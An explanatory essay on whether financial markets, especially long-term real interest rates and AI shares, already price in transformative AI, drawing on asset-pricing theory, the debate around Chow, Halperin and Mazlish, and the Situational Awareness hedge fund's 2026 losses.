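# Whether financial markets price in transformative AI before it arrives

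## What it would mean for a market to price in transformative AI

Investors price in an event when they trade on their expectation of it until asset prices reflect that expectation and further trading on it earns no excess return. If an airline's pilots will probably strike next month, shareholders sell now, and the share price falls before the strike begins. Economists have asked whether investors have priced in transformative AI, meaning AI that changes living standards or human survival on the scale of the industrial revolution. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish raised the question in a January 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. They wanted to forecast AI's arrival without relying on a detailed model of the technology, and long-term interest rates seemed to offer a way to do so.

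The term "transformative AI" covers very different outcomes, all of them large. Chow and colleagues consider two. One is explosive growth of at least 30% a year, which would make an economy nearly fourteen times its original size in a decade, whereas 2% growth would add about a fifth. The other is human extinction, if people build an AI whose aims conflict with their own. Another possible outcome is mass automation. The economist Caleb Maresca models AI that can do most human labour and raises growth from 2% to 11%, according to the abstract in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Some authors write instead about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across nearly all mental work. Because AGI is defined by its ability and transformative AI by its effects, either could in principle arrive without the other.

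Pricing in transformative AI is different from pricing in a profitable product boom. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, distinguish belief in AI's transformative potential from belief in profits that may never become widespread or lasting prosperity. Suppose that AI companies sell many subscriptions and their owners grow rich, but the average household in 2045 lives about as well as it would have without AI. Investors who foresee this will pay more for shares in a few dozen companies, but they have no reason to revalue a thirty-year government bond. If they instead foresee fourteenfold growth or extinction, they have reason to revalue everything that pays out in the distant future, including assets with no connection to AI.

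### Shares, bonds and real interest rates

A share is part ownership of a company, and its holder receives a portion of any dividends the company pays. A bond is a loan that investors can resell. The borrower owes fixed sums on fixed dates, and the bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until the final payment.

Because a bond's payments are fixed, its price and yield move in opposite directions. Take a bond that pays $100 once, in ten years. A buyer who pays $82 earns 2% a year. If lenders come to demand 5%, the price falls to about $61, and the owner has lost a quarter of the bond's value without any default. The *Investor Bulletin* from the SEC, the US securities regulator, warns that even US Treasury bonds carry this risk. As a rule of thumb, traders estimate the percentage loss by multiplying the rise in yield by the bond's duration, which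 is about the average wait for its payments. The rule overstates the loss when yields rise a lot (it gives 30% here, but the actual loss is 25%), but it shows why long bonds react most when views about the distant future change.

The real interest rate is the return on lending after inflation. Yields on the US government's Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) measure it fairly directly. According to TreasuryDirect's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)*, the principal of these bonds follows the consumer price index, and they pay a fixed rate on the adjusted principal for 5, 10 or 30 years. The longest therefore reach well into the period in which many people expect transformative AI. Chow and colleagues caution that TIPS yields also include some compensation for risk and for thin trading.

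### The pricing rule

One rule connects all these assets. Campbell (2014), in *Empirical Asset Pricing*, derives it from an imaginary set of tickets. For every possible future s there is a ticket that pays $1 if that future comes about and nothing otherwise. Any asset amounts to a bundle of such tickets, and it must cost what the bundle costs, or a trader could buy the cheaper of the two, sell the dearer and keep the difference without risk. If q(s) is the ticket's price and X(s) the asset's payoff in future s, then

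P = Σ q(s) × X(s).

The price of a ticket depends on how probable its future is and on how badly people will want a dollar there. Campbell separates the two by dividing the ticket's price by the probability π(s), which gives M(s) = q(s)/π(s). The rule becomes

P = Σ π(s) × X(s) × M(s) = E[MX].

An asset's price is a sum over all possible futures. Each future adds its probability, times what the asset pays in it, times the value today of a dollar received in it. Economists call this last term the stochastic discount factor, or M. It is high in futures where money is scarce, low where everyone has plenty, and zero where money is useless. For example, people pay more for fire insurance than it pays out on average, because the money comes when they have just lost a house.

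A safe bond pays the same in every future, so its price depends only on the average of M. In Campbell's example, a one-year real interest rate of 2% implies an average M of 1/1.02, or about 0.98. The Ramsey rule, which links interest rates to impatience and expected growth, is a special case of this relation.

A made-up example with two futures shows what the rule implies for AI. In the ordinary future, a dollar ten years from now is worth 90 cents today. In the transformative future, AI has transformed the economy, and that dollar's value today depends on what kind of transformation it was. A safe bond pays $100 in either future. A share in an AI company pays $100 in the ordinary future and $1,000 in the transformative one.

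| Chance of transformative AI | Value today of a dollar if it arrives | Price of the bond | Bond's yield per year | Price of the AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $90 | 1.1% | $90 |
| 10% | $0.90 (investors no richer) | $90 | 1.1% | $171 |
| 10% | $0.10 (everyone rich) | $82 | 2.0% | $91 |
| 10% | $0 (extinction) | $81 | 2.1% | $81 |
| 10% | $1.50 (investors poorer) | $96 | 0.4% | $231 |

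In the product boom row, investors end up no richer, so the share price nearly doubles and the bond price does not change. In the row where everyone is rich, the same tenfold payoff raises the share price by only one dollar, because it comes when nobody much needs the money, while the bond's yield nearly doubles. Extinction raises the yield by almost as much. If bondholders instead expect to be poorer, say because machines take their wages, the bond's price rises and its yield falls. Much of the later dispute is about which row describes the world.

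### How it could be near and not show

The rule leaves four ways for transformative AI to be close at hand and yet barely visible in a price.

Investors may think transformative AI is unlikely, rightly or wrongly. If the chance in the example falls to 1%, and a dollar would be worth ten cents after AI arrives, the bond costs $89.20. Its yield is then about nine basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) higher than it would be with no chance of AI. Ordinary economic news can easily move yields by more than that.

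Investors may also think transformative AI is likely but have no idea what a given asset will pay. Imagine ten AI companies, one of which will pay $1,000 a share while the other nine pay nothing. An investor who cannot pick the winner expects $100 from each share in the transformative future. If a dollar in that future is valued at ten cents, each share costs $82, the same as the bond. The gains might also go to customers through low prices or to governments through taxes. Andrews and Farboodi study bonds because a safe bond's payout is known, so only a change in M can move its price, while a share price can also move because expected payouts changed.

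A dollar may be worth little in the transformative future. This makes expectations of AI much harder to detect in share prices than in bond prices, because bond prices fall when future money is worth less. But bond prices can also fail to reflect AI if its possible effects offset each other. Suppose the 10% chance of transformative AI is split equally between a future in which a dollar is worth ten cents and one in which hardship makes it worth $1.70. The average is 90 cents, so the bond costs $90, the same as it would if investors had never considered AI.

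Finally, investors who expect transformative AI may not move the price. Chow and colleagues describe asset prices as roughly an average of investors' views, weighted by wealth. If investors with 2% of the money put the chance at 50% and everyone else puts it at zero, the weighted average is 1%, which brings the bond back to $89.20. The believers could bet more heavily by borrowing bonds and selling them, but they would profit only if other investors came to agree with them while money was still useful. One reader of the 2023 essay replied that traders had no probability of transformative AI in mind at all. Others doubted that professional investors had overlooked such a widely publicised industry.

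### Efficient markets, and why nobody can test them alone

Economists have long asked whether a well-informed minority of investors is enough to make a market efficient. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. As Cochrane (2013) describes in *Eugene Fama*, when there is a sign that an asset will be worth more, traders compete to buy it and bid up its price until the price reflects the news. Fama thought that "sufficient numbers" of informed investors might be enough, even if others were uninformed or investors disagreed.

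The efficient market hypothesis has three usual forms, which differ in which information they say prices reflect. In the weak form, nobody can systematically beat the market by studying past prices. The semi-strong form extends this to all public information, which for AI would include released models, test results and company announcements. The strong form adds private information, such as what a laboratory's staff know about an unreleased model. Few economists take the strong form literally. Fama (1991), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called even the general claim false in its extreme version, because information and trading cost money. He considered it more sensible to say that prices reflect information up to the point where acting on it is no longer worth the cost. This qualification matters for transformative AI, because a bet on it might take thirty years to pay off.

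None of the forms requires prices to be right. An efficient price is the best available guess, and Chow and colleagues say that it is almost certainly wrong.

The supporting evidence is strongest over days and weeks. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Understanding Asset Prices* (2013) reproduces a study of 88 US companies that announced their first dividends. Their shares rose by about 5% around the announcement and showed no significant abnormal return afterwards, so a trader who read the news in the morning paper was too late to profit from it. Over years, however, returns are partly predictable. The ratio of dividends to share prices explains 15% of the variation in shares' excess returns one year ahead and 60% over five years. That could mean that investors misprice shares, or that the reward they demand for bearing risk varies.

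Testing whether a market prices in transformative AI requires a theory of what the correct price would be. This is an instance of Fama's joint hypothesis problem, which is that any test of whether prices reflect information also tests some model of the correct price. Fama told the interviewer Walker in *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?* that nobody can claim that prices reflect all information "unless you take a stance on what the price should be."

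This problem is severe for AI. The thirty-year real interest rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Investors may have considered transformative AI and judged it remote, they may have overlooked it, or they may have expected it, in which case the theory that this expectation raises interest rates is wrong. The yield alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because a price combines how likely investors think an outcome is with how much they would value money in it. If a ticket that pays $1 in the transformative future sells for one cent, its buyers may see a 10% chance of a world where a dollar is worth ten cents, or a 1% chance of one where it is worth a full dollar.

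Event studies compare price changes around chosen dates with price changes at other times. They avoid part of the difficulty because the proper reward for risk seldom changes much within a few days. They can show that AI news moved a price, but inferring investors' beliefs from that movement still requires a model of M.

### The competing positions

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that investors do not expect transformative AI soon. Under standard theory, the prospect of either faster growth or extinction should raise real interest rates, but long-term rates were low when they wrote.

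Andrews and Farboodi examined 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025 and found that long-term Treasury yields fell around them. They interpret this as a sign that investors may take transformative AI seriously. They also cite Wachter and Wachter (2026), who infer high growth expectations, with wide uncertainty, from large technology companies' spending on AI.

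In Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households save to own a larger share of the future AI workforce, and interest rates rise before the technology arrives. In Maresca's 2026 model, however, the safe rate falls to near zero while growth accelerates, so Maresca advises caution in reading long-term yields as a signal of investors' expectations.

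The remaining argument is that prices could not reflect an expectation of transformative AI even if informed people held it, because a correct bet might never pay off. Chow and colleagues accept that this could happen if a hostile AI took over practically overnight, before other investors noticed. They think that relying on this argument requires both believing in so sudden a takeover and being quite sceptical about markets. Critics add that hardly any professional trader can hold a losing position for a decade.

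## Whether informed traders have already moved prices

Anyone who thinks that transformative AI is near and that prices do not reflect it has to explain why professional traders have passed up the profit. AI has been front-page news for years. Hedge funds, which invest for institutions and rich clients and keep a share of the profits, can hire people who understand the technology and trade on their conclusions the same day. Chow and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a rise of three percentage points in long-term interest rates would put about $1 trillion at stake in US government bonds alone. The Japan Times' *What the markets really think about AI* (2025) similarly argues that sophisticated investors in general risk money on their convictions, so if they thought AI might transform the economy, asset prices should reflect it.

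People who follow AI closely often say that some quantitative trader, or quant, has already taken any easy profit. One student who had asked quants about AGI at recruiting events, and usually got well-informed answers, wondered why anyone would trust their own guess over a hedge fund's.

In 2023 several readers objected that the idea was too strange for most traders to have considered. Chow and colleagues replied that this argument would apply to any claim that a market has mispriced something, and asked what made AI different. Everyone who claims an edge thinks that others have missed something, they argued, and every bet against a wrong price relies on others recognizing the error later.

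Even if informed traders have already moved prices, they may not expect transformative AI soon. A fund that has studied AI for a year and settled on a 2% chance of transformation by 2040 has priced it in as fully as a fund that has settled on 60%, since both have removed the easy profit. Chow and colleagues could therefore start from great confidence in traders and conclude that traders expect no transformation for decades. But if informed traders have not acted on the subject at all, neither a low bond yield nor a high share price reflects a considered opinion about it.

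### How a minority can set a price

One critic in the 2023 discussion argued that hardly anyone expected AGI within thirty years, including the rich and influential, so it was unsurprising that market prices did not reflect it. Halperin objected strongly, writing under Chow and colleagues' essay that market prices are "not a democracy". He argued that the people who know most have the most to gain from trading, so they trade and determine the price. Another reader recalled that share traders had worked out the role of lithium in the hydrogen bomb when most people knew nothing of it.

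A textbook model shows when a minority has this power. Suppose each investor buys more of an asset the further its price lies below their own valuation, and less of it the more risk they see. With two groups trading against each other, the price settles at a weighted average of their valuations V₁ and V₂:

P = (w₁V₁ + w₂V₂) / (w₁ + w₂), where w = the group's money ÷ the variance it sees in the payoff.

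Suppose believers in AGI think a share is worth $200, everyone else thinks it is worth $100, and the believers have 5% of the money. The price is $105 if both groups see the same risk. But if the believers' knowledge cuts the variance they face to a twentieth of what others face, their weight in the price rises from 0.05 to 1, against 0.95 for everyone else, and the price is $151.

An analyst who has worked out that one company will buy another next month faces little uncertainty about the target's share price. Someone convinced that AGI will arrive by 2032 still faces most of the uncertainty about any single price, because they don't know which company will win, what governments will tax, or where interest rates will go in the meantime. Believers in AGI should therefore expect to move prices roughly in proportion to their money.

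Halperin pointed out that informed traders can move prices without much trading. He cited the no-trade theorem, which the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982. It concerns rational traders who start from the same assumptions and differ only in what they have learned since. If one of them offers to buy at $100, the others infer that the buyer knows something they don't and refuse to sell. The price can then jump to $150 without any shares changing hands.

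Another reader doubted that this would happen with AGI. If investors with $1 trillion expected AGI soon and tried to buy up chip, cloud and AI companies, the reader argued, they could buy only a small fraction of those industries at current prices, and a larger pool of investors would willingly sell to them as prices rose. The reader guessed that people who expected AGI by the 2030s held less than $1 trillion. Another critic asked Halperin how prices could reflect AGI if most fund managers and billionaires dismissed the possibility of it arriving within thirty years, and why those sceptics wouldn't take the other side of every trade.

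Halperin called the trillion-dollar objection a general argument against prices ever moving. As a general argument it fails, since small groups of well-informed traders regularly move the shares of takeover targets. But the no-trade theorem requires other investors to treat a purchase as evidence that the buyer knows something. Investors who have heard the case for AGI and rejected it will treat the purchase as a mistake and sell. They can keep selling for years, whereas investors who bet against a takeover learn within weeks whether they were wrong.

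The two sides also argued over betting markets. After the 2020 US presidential election, people kept betting that Donald Trump would overturn the result. Better-informed bettors won money from them, but for a while partisan money outweighed informed money, so the odds stayed wrong. Halperin answered that government bond markets are orders of magnitude larger and lack the limits on bet size that hamper political betting sites. The critic replied that the same odds had appeared on cryptocurrency markets without such limits, and that the winners ended up with only slightly more money to correct the next mistake.

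Some investors on the other side of a bond trade have no view on AI. Banks hold government bonds to satisfy capital rules, and pension funds hold them to match the pensions they owe. A pension manager who sold long bonds because AI might end the world before 2045 would struggle to justify the sale to the regulator. Such investors make up a large part of the bond market, and they will not adjust their holdings because a few hedge funds have changed their minds.

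### What quants' models are built to find

The claim that some quant has already done the work depends on what quants do. Many of them use factor models, which explain the return r on a share over some period by a few influences that many shares have in common:

r = α + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + ε.

Each f is the return on one influence, such as the whole market, small companies or recent winners, and each β measures how strongly the share responds to it. Quants estimate these numbers from past returns. They then look for shares with a positive α, the average return that the common influences leave unexplained, and use the βs to avoid unintended bets. If AI shares move together, a factor model will detect this. It might show that a utility company's shares gain 0.8% when a basket of AI shares gains 1%. A fund can use that number to limit its exposure to AI, but it isn't an estimate of how likely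 AGI is.

Statistical arbitrage exploits smaller, shorter-lived price patterns. Shares in two memory-chip makers, for example, usually rise and fall together. If one drops 3% on a quiet afternoon and the other doesn't, the trader buys the first, sells the second and waits for the gap to close. These positions commonly last from a few seconds to a few weeks, while factor portfolios may last months or a year. One reader in the 2023 discussion said nobody at Jane Street, a large trading firm whose staff follow debates about AI, makes multi-year bets on interest rates with the firm's money. Anyone who wanted to would have to leave and find backers with hundreds of millions of dollars.

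Prices can reflect the distant future even when traders hold assets only briefly. A trader who will sell next month cares what the next buyer will pay, and that buyer cares what the one after will pay. But the chain has to end with someone who has a view of the 2040s and invests money based on it.

Past data cannot supply that view. Suppose a model uses sixty years of records, none of which includes transformative AI. By the usual statistical standard, those records are compatible with any constant annual probability from zero to about 5%. A 5% annual chance amounts to nearly 80% over thirty years, so the same data fit both a world in which transformative AI never comes and one in which it will very probably arrive before a new thirty-year bond matures. A quant can add a judgement about AI by hand, but that judgement comes from the quant's reading, not from the model.

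Traders' own reports suggest that few made that judgement in 2023. One reader of Chow and colleagues' essay, who traded interest rates for a large hedge fund, confirmed that nobody in that market talked about AI greatly increasing growth. The trader said that interest-rate markets do not price in events more than a year or two ahead, even those everyone knows are coming. A war or a pandemic could ruin a ten-year bet on AI long before it paid off, however certain the outcome. A commenter on Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* argues that traders earn money by finding mispriced companies, but no quant gets paid to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%.

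These reports are anecdotes from before most of the AI boom, and traders certainly discuss AI now, in late 2026. One critic who has talked to commodity traders reports that they discuss it in terms of automation over the next few years. The same critic notes that investors bid up the chip maker Nvidia after each good earnings report, as if they were extrapolating its revenue and had no long-run forecast of AI. But good earnings are also a reason to raise a long-run forecast, so this pattern is weaker evidence than it seems that investors lack one.

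In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that OpenAI's new model, Astra, had achieved AGI. On the next trading day Nvidia's shares fell 2%. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, inferred that traders either did not believe Huang or had already priced AGI in. The analyst Gil Luria pointed her instead to CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and depends heavily on OpenAI. Its shares had gained 15%, and Luria thought that Astra had put OpenAI back in the lead after about a year. If Luria is right, traders responded quickly and precisely to news about which AI company was ahead, which they could do without a view on whether AI will transform the economy.

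### What long-run forecasters assume

Large asset managers publish ten-year forecasts of the returns on shares and bonds, which pension funds and financial advisers use to decide how much of each to hold. The economists who write these forecasts can include possibilities that have no precedent in the data.

Some asset managers now include AI in their forecasts. In *AI exuberance*, its outlook for 2026, Vanguard, one of the largest, gave the US economy up to a 60% chance of reaching 3% real growth in the coming years, mainly because of investment in AI. But it forecast returns of only 4% to 5% a year on US shares over the next five to ten years, because large technology companies had become so expensive. In other words, Vanguard thinks share prices already include much of the gain from AI.

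This gain is small by the standard of transformative AI. An economy growing at 3% a year is only about a third larger after ten years, while explosive growth would make it fourteen times as large. Roytburg reports similar expectations in a survey that Halperin helped run, where most respondents, in groups from ordinary people to AI researchers, expected AI to add about half a percentage point to growth. If the investors who set prices expect similar gains, then prices already reflect AI, but little or no chance of transformative AI.

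Roytburg takes the survey to mean that the market aggregates the general public's views. This is hard to reconcile with Halperin's 2023 argument that the best-informed traders set the price whatever the public thinks. Both can be right only if those traders agree with the public, or lack the money or motive to push prices away from the public's view.

### Why nobody may pay to find out

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, a 1980 paper by Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz, explains why traders might lack a motive to do research. Research costs money, and if prices already reflected everything it could uncover, nobody who paid for it would earn that money back. Everyone would stop paying, and prices would then reflect none of what research could uncover. The market therefore settles in between, with prices just inaccurate enough to reward the people who study them.

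In their model, that balance is reached when

a × c = ½ ln [ Var(u | price) / Var(u | research) ].

Here c is the cost of the research, a is the trader's aversion to risk, and u is what the asset will pay. The fraction compares the uncertainty left for a trader who only looks at the price with the uncertainty left for one who has done the research. The more uncertainty the research removes, the more it is worth.

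The formula suggests where money for AI research will go. If a trader plans to sell a thirty-year bond within a year, the sale price will depend mostly on inflation, central banks and government borrowing. If excellent research on the date of AGI removes 1% of the variance in that price, the right-hand side is about 0.005. For a trader in memory chips, good research on AI demand might remove half the variance, which gives about 0.35. On these made-up figures, the chip trader would pay roughly seventy times as much for the research. Informed people may therefore rationally crowd into chip shares and leave long bonds alone.

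In *All of CarlShulman's Comments + Replies*, Shulman argues that investors can profit from expecting AGI soon. People who foresaw rising AI sales had already made a lot of money from Nvidia, DeepMind and OpenAI. Shulman considers AI shares a much better indicator than interest rates, which lag behind. Each advance in AI raises expected sales, and shareholders can profit from that long before AGI arrives.

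### How a correct fund can fail

A well-informed trader may be right and still go bankrupt, as Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997). Few people know enough to spot a wrong price, and they mostly trade with other people's money. Their clients go by results because they cannot evaluate the reasoning. If a wrong price gets worse before it gets better, their fund loses money, clients withdraw, and the fund has to sell when the opportunity is at its best.

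A hypothetical fund expects transformative AI in ten years and finds a share priced at $100 that will be worth $300 when AI arrives. It buys two million shares with $100 million from clients and $100 million in borrowed money. The lender requires the clients' money to always make up at least 40% of the position. For simplicity, the example ignores fees, interest and any effect of the fund's trades on the price.

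| | Share price | Shares held | Value of shares | Debt | Clients' money in the fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $100 | 2 million | $200m | $100m | $100m |
| End of year 1 | $75 | 2 million | $150m | $100m | $50m |
| After withdrawals and forced sales | $75 | 1 million | $75m | $45m | $30m |
| End of year 2 | $60 | 1 million | $60m | $45m | $15m |
| After the fund closes | $60 | none | – | – | – |

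In the first year the share falls by a quarter and the clients lose half their money. They withdraw $20 million. The remaining $30 million can support a position of only $75 million, so the fund has to sell half its shares. After the share falls again, the rest of the clients leave. In total, the clients get back $35 million of their $100 million. In year ten the share reaches $300, as the fund predicted. If the clients and the lender had been willing to wait, the two million shares would have been worth $600 million, or $500 million after repaying the debt.

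Shleifer and Vishny model the clients' reaction as F₂ = F₁ − a × (trading loss), where F₁ and F₂ are the fund's capital before and after, and a here is how sensitive clients are to losses. If a is 1, the fund loses only what its trades lost. In the example, a trading loss of $50 million in the first year reduced the fund's capital by $70 million, so a is 1.4.

The fund bought two million shares at the start. By the end of the second year it had sold them all, putting downward pressure on the price, although its opinion had not changed and the shares had become a better bargain. Anyone inferring informed opinion from the price at that moment would have concluded the opposite of what the fund believed.

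A fund without debt would have lasted longer, since no lender could force it to sell. But its clients would still have been down 40% after two years, and their only reassurance would have been the manager's forecast for year ten.

### The rise and fall of Situational Awareness

The hedge fund Situational Awareness is the largest known test of these ideas. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, founded it in 2024 after publishing an essay of the same name, which argued that AGI could arrive within years. Buchwald (2026), in *Situational Awareness, the hedge fund making headlines, explained*, reports that the firm was founded on the premise that AI would affect investors' returns worldwide more than anything else over the next ten years. An investor told Goldman (2025), in *As AI bubble warnings mount*, that Aschenbrenner thought only the world's most liquid markets were big enough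 for investors to profit fully from AGI.

The fund started with about $225 million, according to Protos' *Leopold Aschenbrenner is back to losing money in AI stocks* (2026), and had passed $1.5 billion by October 2025. It gained 439% in the first half of 2026. Financial Express' *‘Very expensive scars’* puts its assets at around $45 billion by the start of July, while Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, citing the Financial Times, gives only "more than $20bn". On either figure, believers in short timelines had multiplied their capital in two years through profits and new clients, far beyond anything the critics of 2023 had seen.

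Then AI shares fell. According to Mint's *From Nvidia to gold*, at the beginning of July the fund owned $1.60 of shares it expected to rise for every dollar of clients' money, and had borrowed and sold $1 of shares it expected to fall. Its holdings in the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Kioxia lost 55% to 65%, while some of the software and outsourcing companies it had bet against gained as much as 50%. With that much exposure, a fund can lose heavily on smaller moves. If its holdings fall by 35% on average and the shares it has sold rise by 11%, it loses 67% of its clients' money, which is what Situational Awareness lost in July.

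The fund's banks demanded more security, and at the end of the month it sold about $16 billion of shares in a single block to Citadel, a larger rival, for less than the market price. JPMorgan withdrew its lending. Aschenbrenner told clients that the situation was "essentially similar to a bank run": selling pressure grew on shares that the public associated with the fund, which weakened it further. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* points out that the construction boom the fund had predicted was happening, and that some of the shares recovered right after the sale.

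This is close to what Shleifer and Vishny described, though it took a month instead of two years and the lenders did the damage before the clients could. One important difference from their model is that another professional investor, Citadel, had the money and expertise to step in and buy the shares at a discount. The low price was reason enough for Citadel to buy, whether or not it believed in AGI.

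Despite its third-quarter loss, the fund was still up 88.5% for the year through September, according to Bloomberg's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Wild Third Quarter, Report Says*. IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026) calculates that £100 invested in January became £539 by the end of June and about £189 by the end of September. But someone who invested £100 on the first of July had £35 left and would need a gain of 186% to break even. The fund was at its largest just before the fall, so it lost a very large sum. Protos reports that the Financial Times called the losses the largest in hedge fund history.

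By November the fund managed more than $10 billion, mostly in private companies, and Aschenbrenner was talking to banks about borrowing again. He had not lowered his forecasts. According to Mint, the fund's November letter predicts that Anthropic's own model will automate 95% of the company's research within a year. The fund's financial model projects that Anthropic's annualized revenue will be $420 billion to $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027. Analysts' average forecast for the whole of that year was $130 billion, according to IBTimes UK. The figures are not strictly comparable, because a company growing this fast earns far more in December than in January, but that alone cannot explain such a wide gap. Aschenbrenner called Anthropic "shockingly cheap". He has a reason to say so, since he may soon raise money. Still, he is one of the best-informed investors who believe in transformative AI,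 and he evidently does not think other traders have priced it in.

How much such investors could move prices depends on the size of the market. At $45 billion, the fund would have been a large holder of memory-chip shares, but that sum is only about a quarter of one percent of the roughly $17 trillion of US government bonds in private hands when Chow and colleagues wrote. The press accounts do not describe any large bet on bonds, although Aschenbrenner knew the argument about interest rates, since Chow and colleagues thanked him for conversations or comments on their essay. They describe trades in chip makers, data centres and software companies, whose shares would respond to a profitable product boom in much the same way as to transformative AI.

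## The case that interest rates show markets do not expect it soon

Chow and colleagues looked at bonds instead of shares because both of the outcomes they consider, explosive growth and extinction, should raise long-term real interest rates. Share prices are harder to interpret because growth might raise them and extinction would make shares worthless. An unchanged share price could therefore mean that investors expect neither outcome or some of each.

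Halperin told Benzell and Fradkin, in the *Basil Halperin* episode of their economics podcast, that he periodically looks for direct, long-term bets on growth or advanced AI and finds almost none. The best he knew of was a contract on whether a computer would, by 2030, pass a demanding version of the Turing test, which requires it to pass for human in conversation. Forecasting sites such as Metaculus collect predictions about AI, but their users don't have traders' financial incentive.

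People who expect to be rich or dead soon have little reason to save. When people save less, borrowers have to pay higher interest rates. Long-term real rates were low at the start of 2023, so investors evidently expected neither outcome. An appendix to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses the same reasoning, and adds that people who foresaw a catastrophe might rush to spend their money and bid up the price of enjoyable goods. Chow and colleagues later turned their essay into an academic paper. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, AI still strongly affects interest rates in the 2026 version, but its effect on the equity premium, the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe bonds, is ambiguous.

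### Why growth and extinction should both raise rates

Suppose a household is deciding whether to lend $100 for a year. It would rather have things sooner, so it wants 1% for waiting. It also expects to spend 2% more next year than this year, and an extra dollar is worth less to people who already have more. If the value of an extra dollar falls by 1% for every 1% that spending rises, the household wants another 2% to make up for this. It will therefore lend only if it earns about 3%.

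If the market rate were 1%, such households would want to borrow. They can't all borrow from one another, so the rate rises until as many people want to lend as to borrow. Economists call the result the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg.

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, g is the growth of consumption, and σ is the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when consumption rises by 1%. (The academic version of the argument uses σ for the inverse.) With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Economists usually put σ somewhere between 0.5 and 5. Even with σ at 0.5, growth of 30% gives a real rate of 16%, while real rates in the data Chow and colleagues used never exceeded 5%.

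The risk of extinction raises ρ, which includes the chance of not being alive to enjoy the money. Chow and colleagues imagine someone who sees a 50% chance that humanity dies out next year and otherwise expects the same income as now. At an interest rate of zero, this person can borrow $10 and repay only $5 on average, because half the time nobody will be left to repay. Borrowing stays attractive until the rate reaches 100%, when the average repayment is $10.

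People who fear a disaster they would survive, such as a war or a depression, may save more to have something to live on afterwards, and that lowers interest rates. Fear of extinction does not have this effect, because no one would be left to use the savings.

Neither effect depends on how suddenly AI arrives. A thirty-year real rate should be high if people expect to be much richer, or dead, within thirty years, whether growth picks up gradually beforehand or only after the breakthrough. Unequal gains would weaken the growth effect, because people who expect no share of them would keep saving. Chow and colleagues think this objection has limited force, because rates depend most on the people with the most money, and an economy growing at 30% a year would have to benefit nearly everyone.

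### What changes when investors are unsure

Investors know neither whether transformative AI will come nor what it will do, so they have to average over the possibilities. For a bond that makes one inflation-protected payment of $1 in T years, the price is

P = e^(−ρT) × E[u′(C_T) / u′(C₀)],

where u′(C) is the value of an extra dollar to someone who consumes C. This is the rule P = E[MX] with the stochastic discount factor spelled out. The bond's yield is −ln(P)/T.

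For example, suppose a ten-year bond pays $100, ρ is 1%, σ is 1 (log utility), and rates compound continuously. After ten years of 2% growth, people consume 22% more than today, and a dollar is worth 82% of what it is worth to them now. If growth instead jumps to 30% after year five, they consume almost five times as much as today, and a dollar is worth 20% of what it is worth now. If the two futures are equally likely, the average is 51%. Impatience reduces that by about a tenth, which gives a bond price of $46.

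| What may happen at year five | Price today | Yield per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: growth stays at 2% | $74 | 3.0% |
| 50% chance that growth jumps to 30% | $46 | 7.7% |
| 50% chance of extinction | $37 | 9.9% |

Average growth across the two futures in the middle row is 9% a year, and putting that number straight into the Ramsey rule would give a yield of 10%. The true yield is lower because most of the bond's value comes from the future in which growth stays slow.

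The same fact puts a ceiling on how far the prospect of AI can raise a yield. Let q be the chance that transformative AI arrives before the bond matures. Even if money is then worthless, the bond still pays off in the ordinary future, so its price can't fall below 1 − q times what it would otherwise be. The yield can therefore rise by at most

−ln(1 − q) / T.

For a 50% chance over ten years, this is 6.9 percentage points, the difference between 3.0% and 9.9% in the table. For a 10% chance, it is about 1.1 points on a ten-year bond and only 0.35 on a thirty-year bond. Investors could therefore take transformative AI seriously without making long-term yields look unusual.

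Uncertainty can also push in the other direction. If growth varies around its average in a bell-shaped way, the rule becomes

r = ρ + σg − ½σ²Var,

where Var is the variance of growth. In ordinary times the last term is tiny. But suppose AI raises expected growth from 2% to 3% and also raises its standard deviation from 2 to 20 percentage points. The rate then falls from 3% to 2%, because people save in case things go badly. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2023 paper, and in the model by Maresca that Marginal Revolution featured, safe rates fall although growth accelerates. The 2023 paper names two more exceptions. Growth would not raise rates if people cared only about how much they had compared with others, or if AI kept inventing goods so desirable that an extra dollar never lost its appeal. Extinction risk would still raise rates in both cases.

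### The 2023 model

Chow and colleagues put AI forecasters' expectations into the same kind of calculation to find out what rates would be if investors shared them. They took the timeline from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had estimated when computers would have enough power to match the human brain. Her 2022 forecast, smoothed, gives a 2% chance of transformative AI each year until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052. The total chance over thirty years is about 63%.

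The model assumes a 15% chance that AI causes extinction once it arrives. This was the median estimate of the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. If AI arrives and does not cause extinction, growth rises to 30% a year. If transformative AI never comes, growth stays at 1.8%. As before, ρ is 1% and σ is 1. The model gives a real rate of 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI, and a thirty-year rate of 5.9% with Cotra's timeline. The actual rate was 1.6%.

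| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the thirty-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
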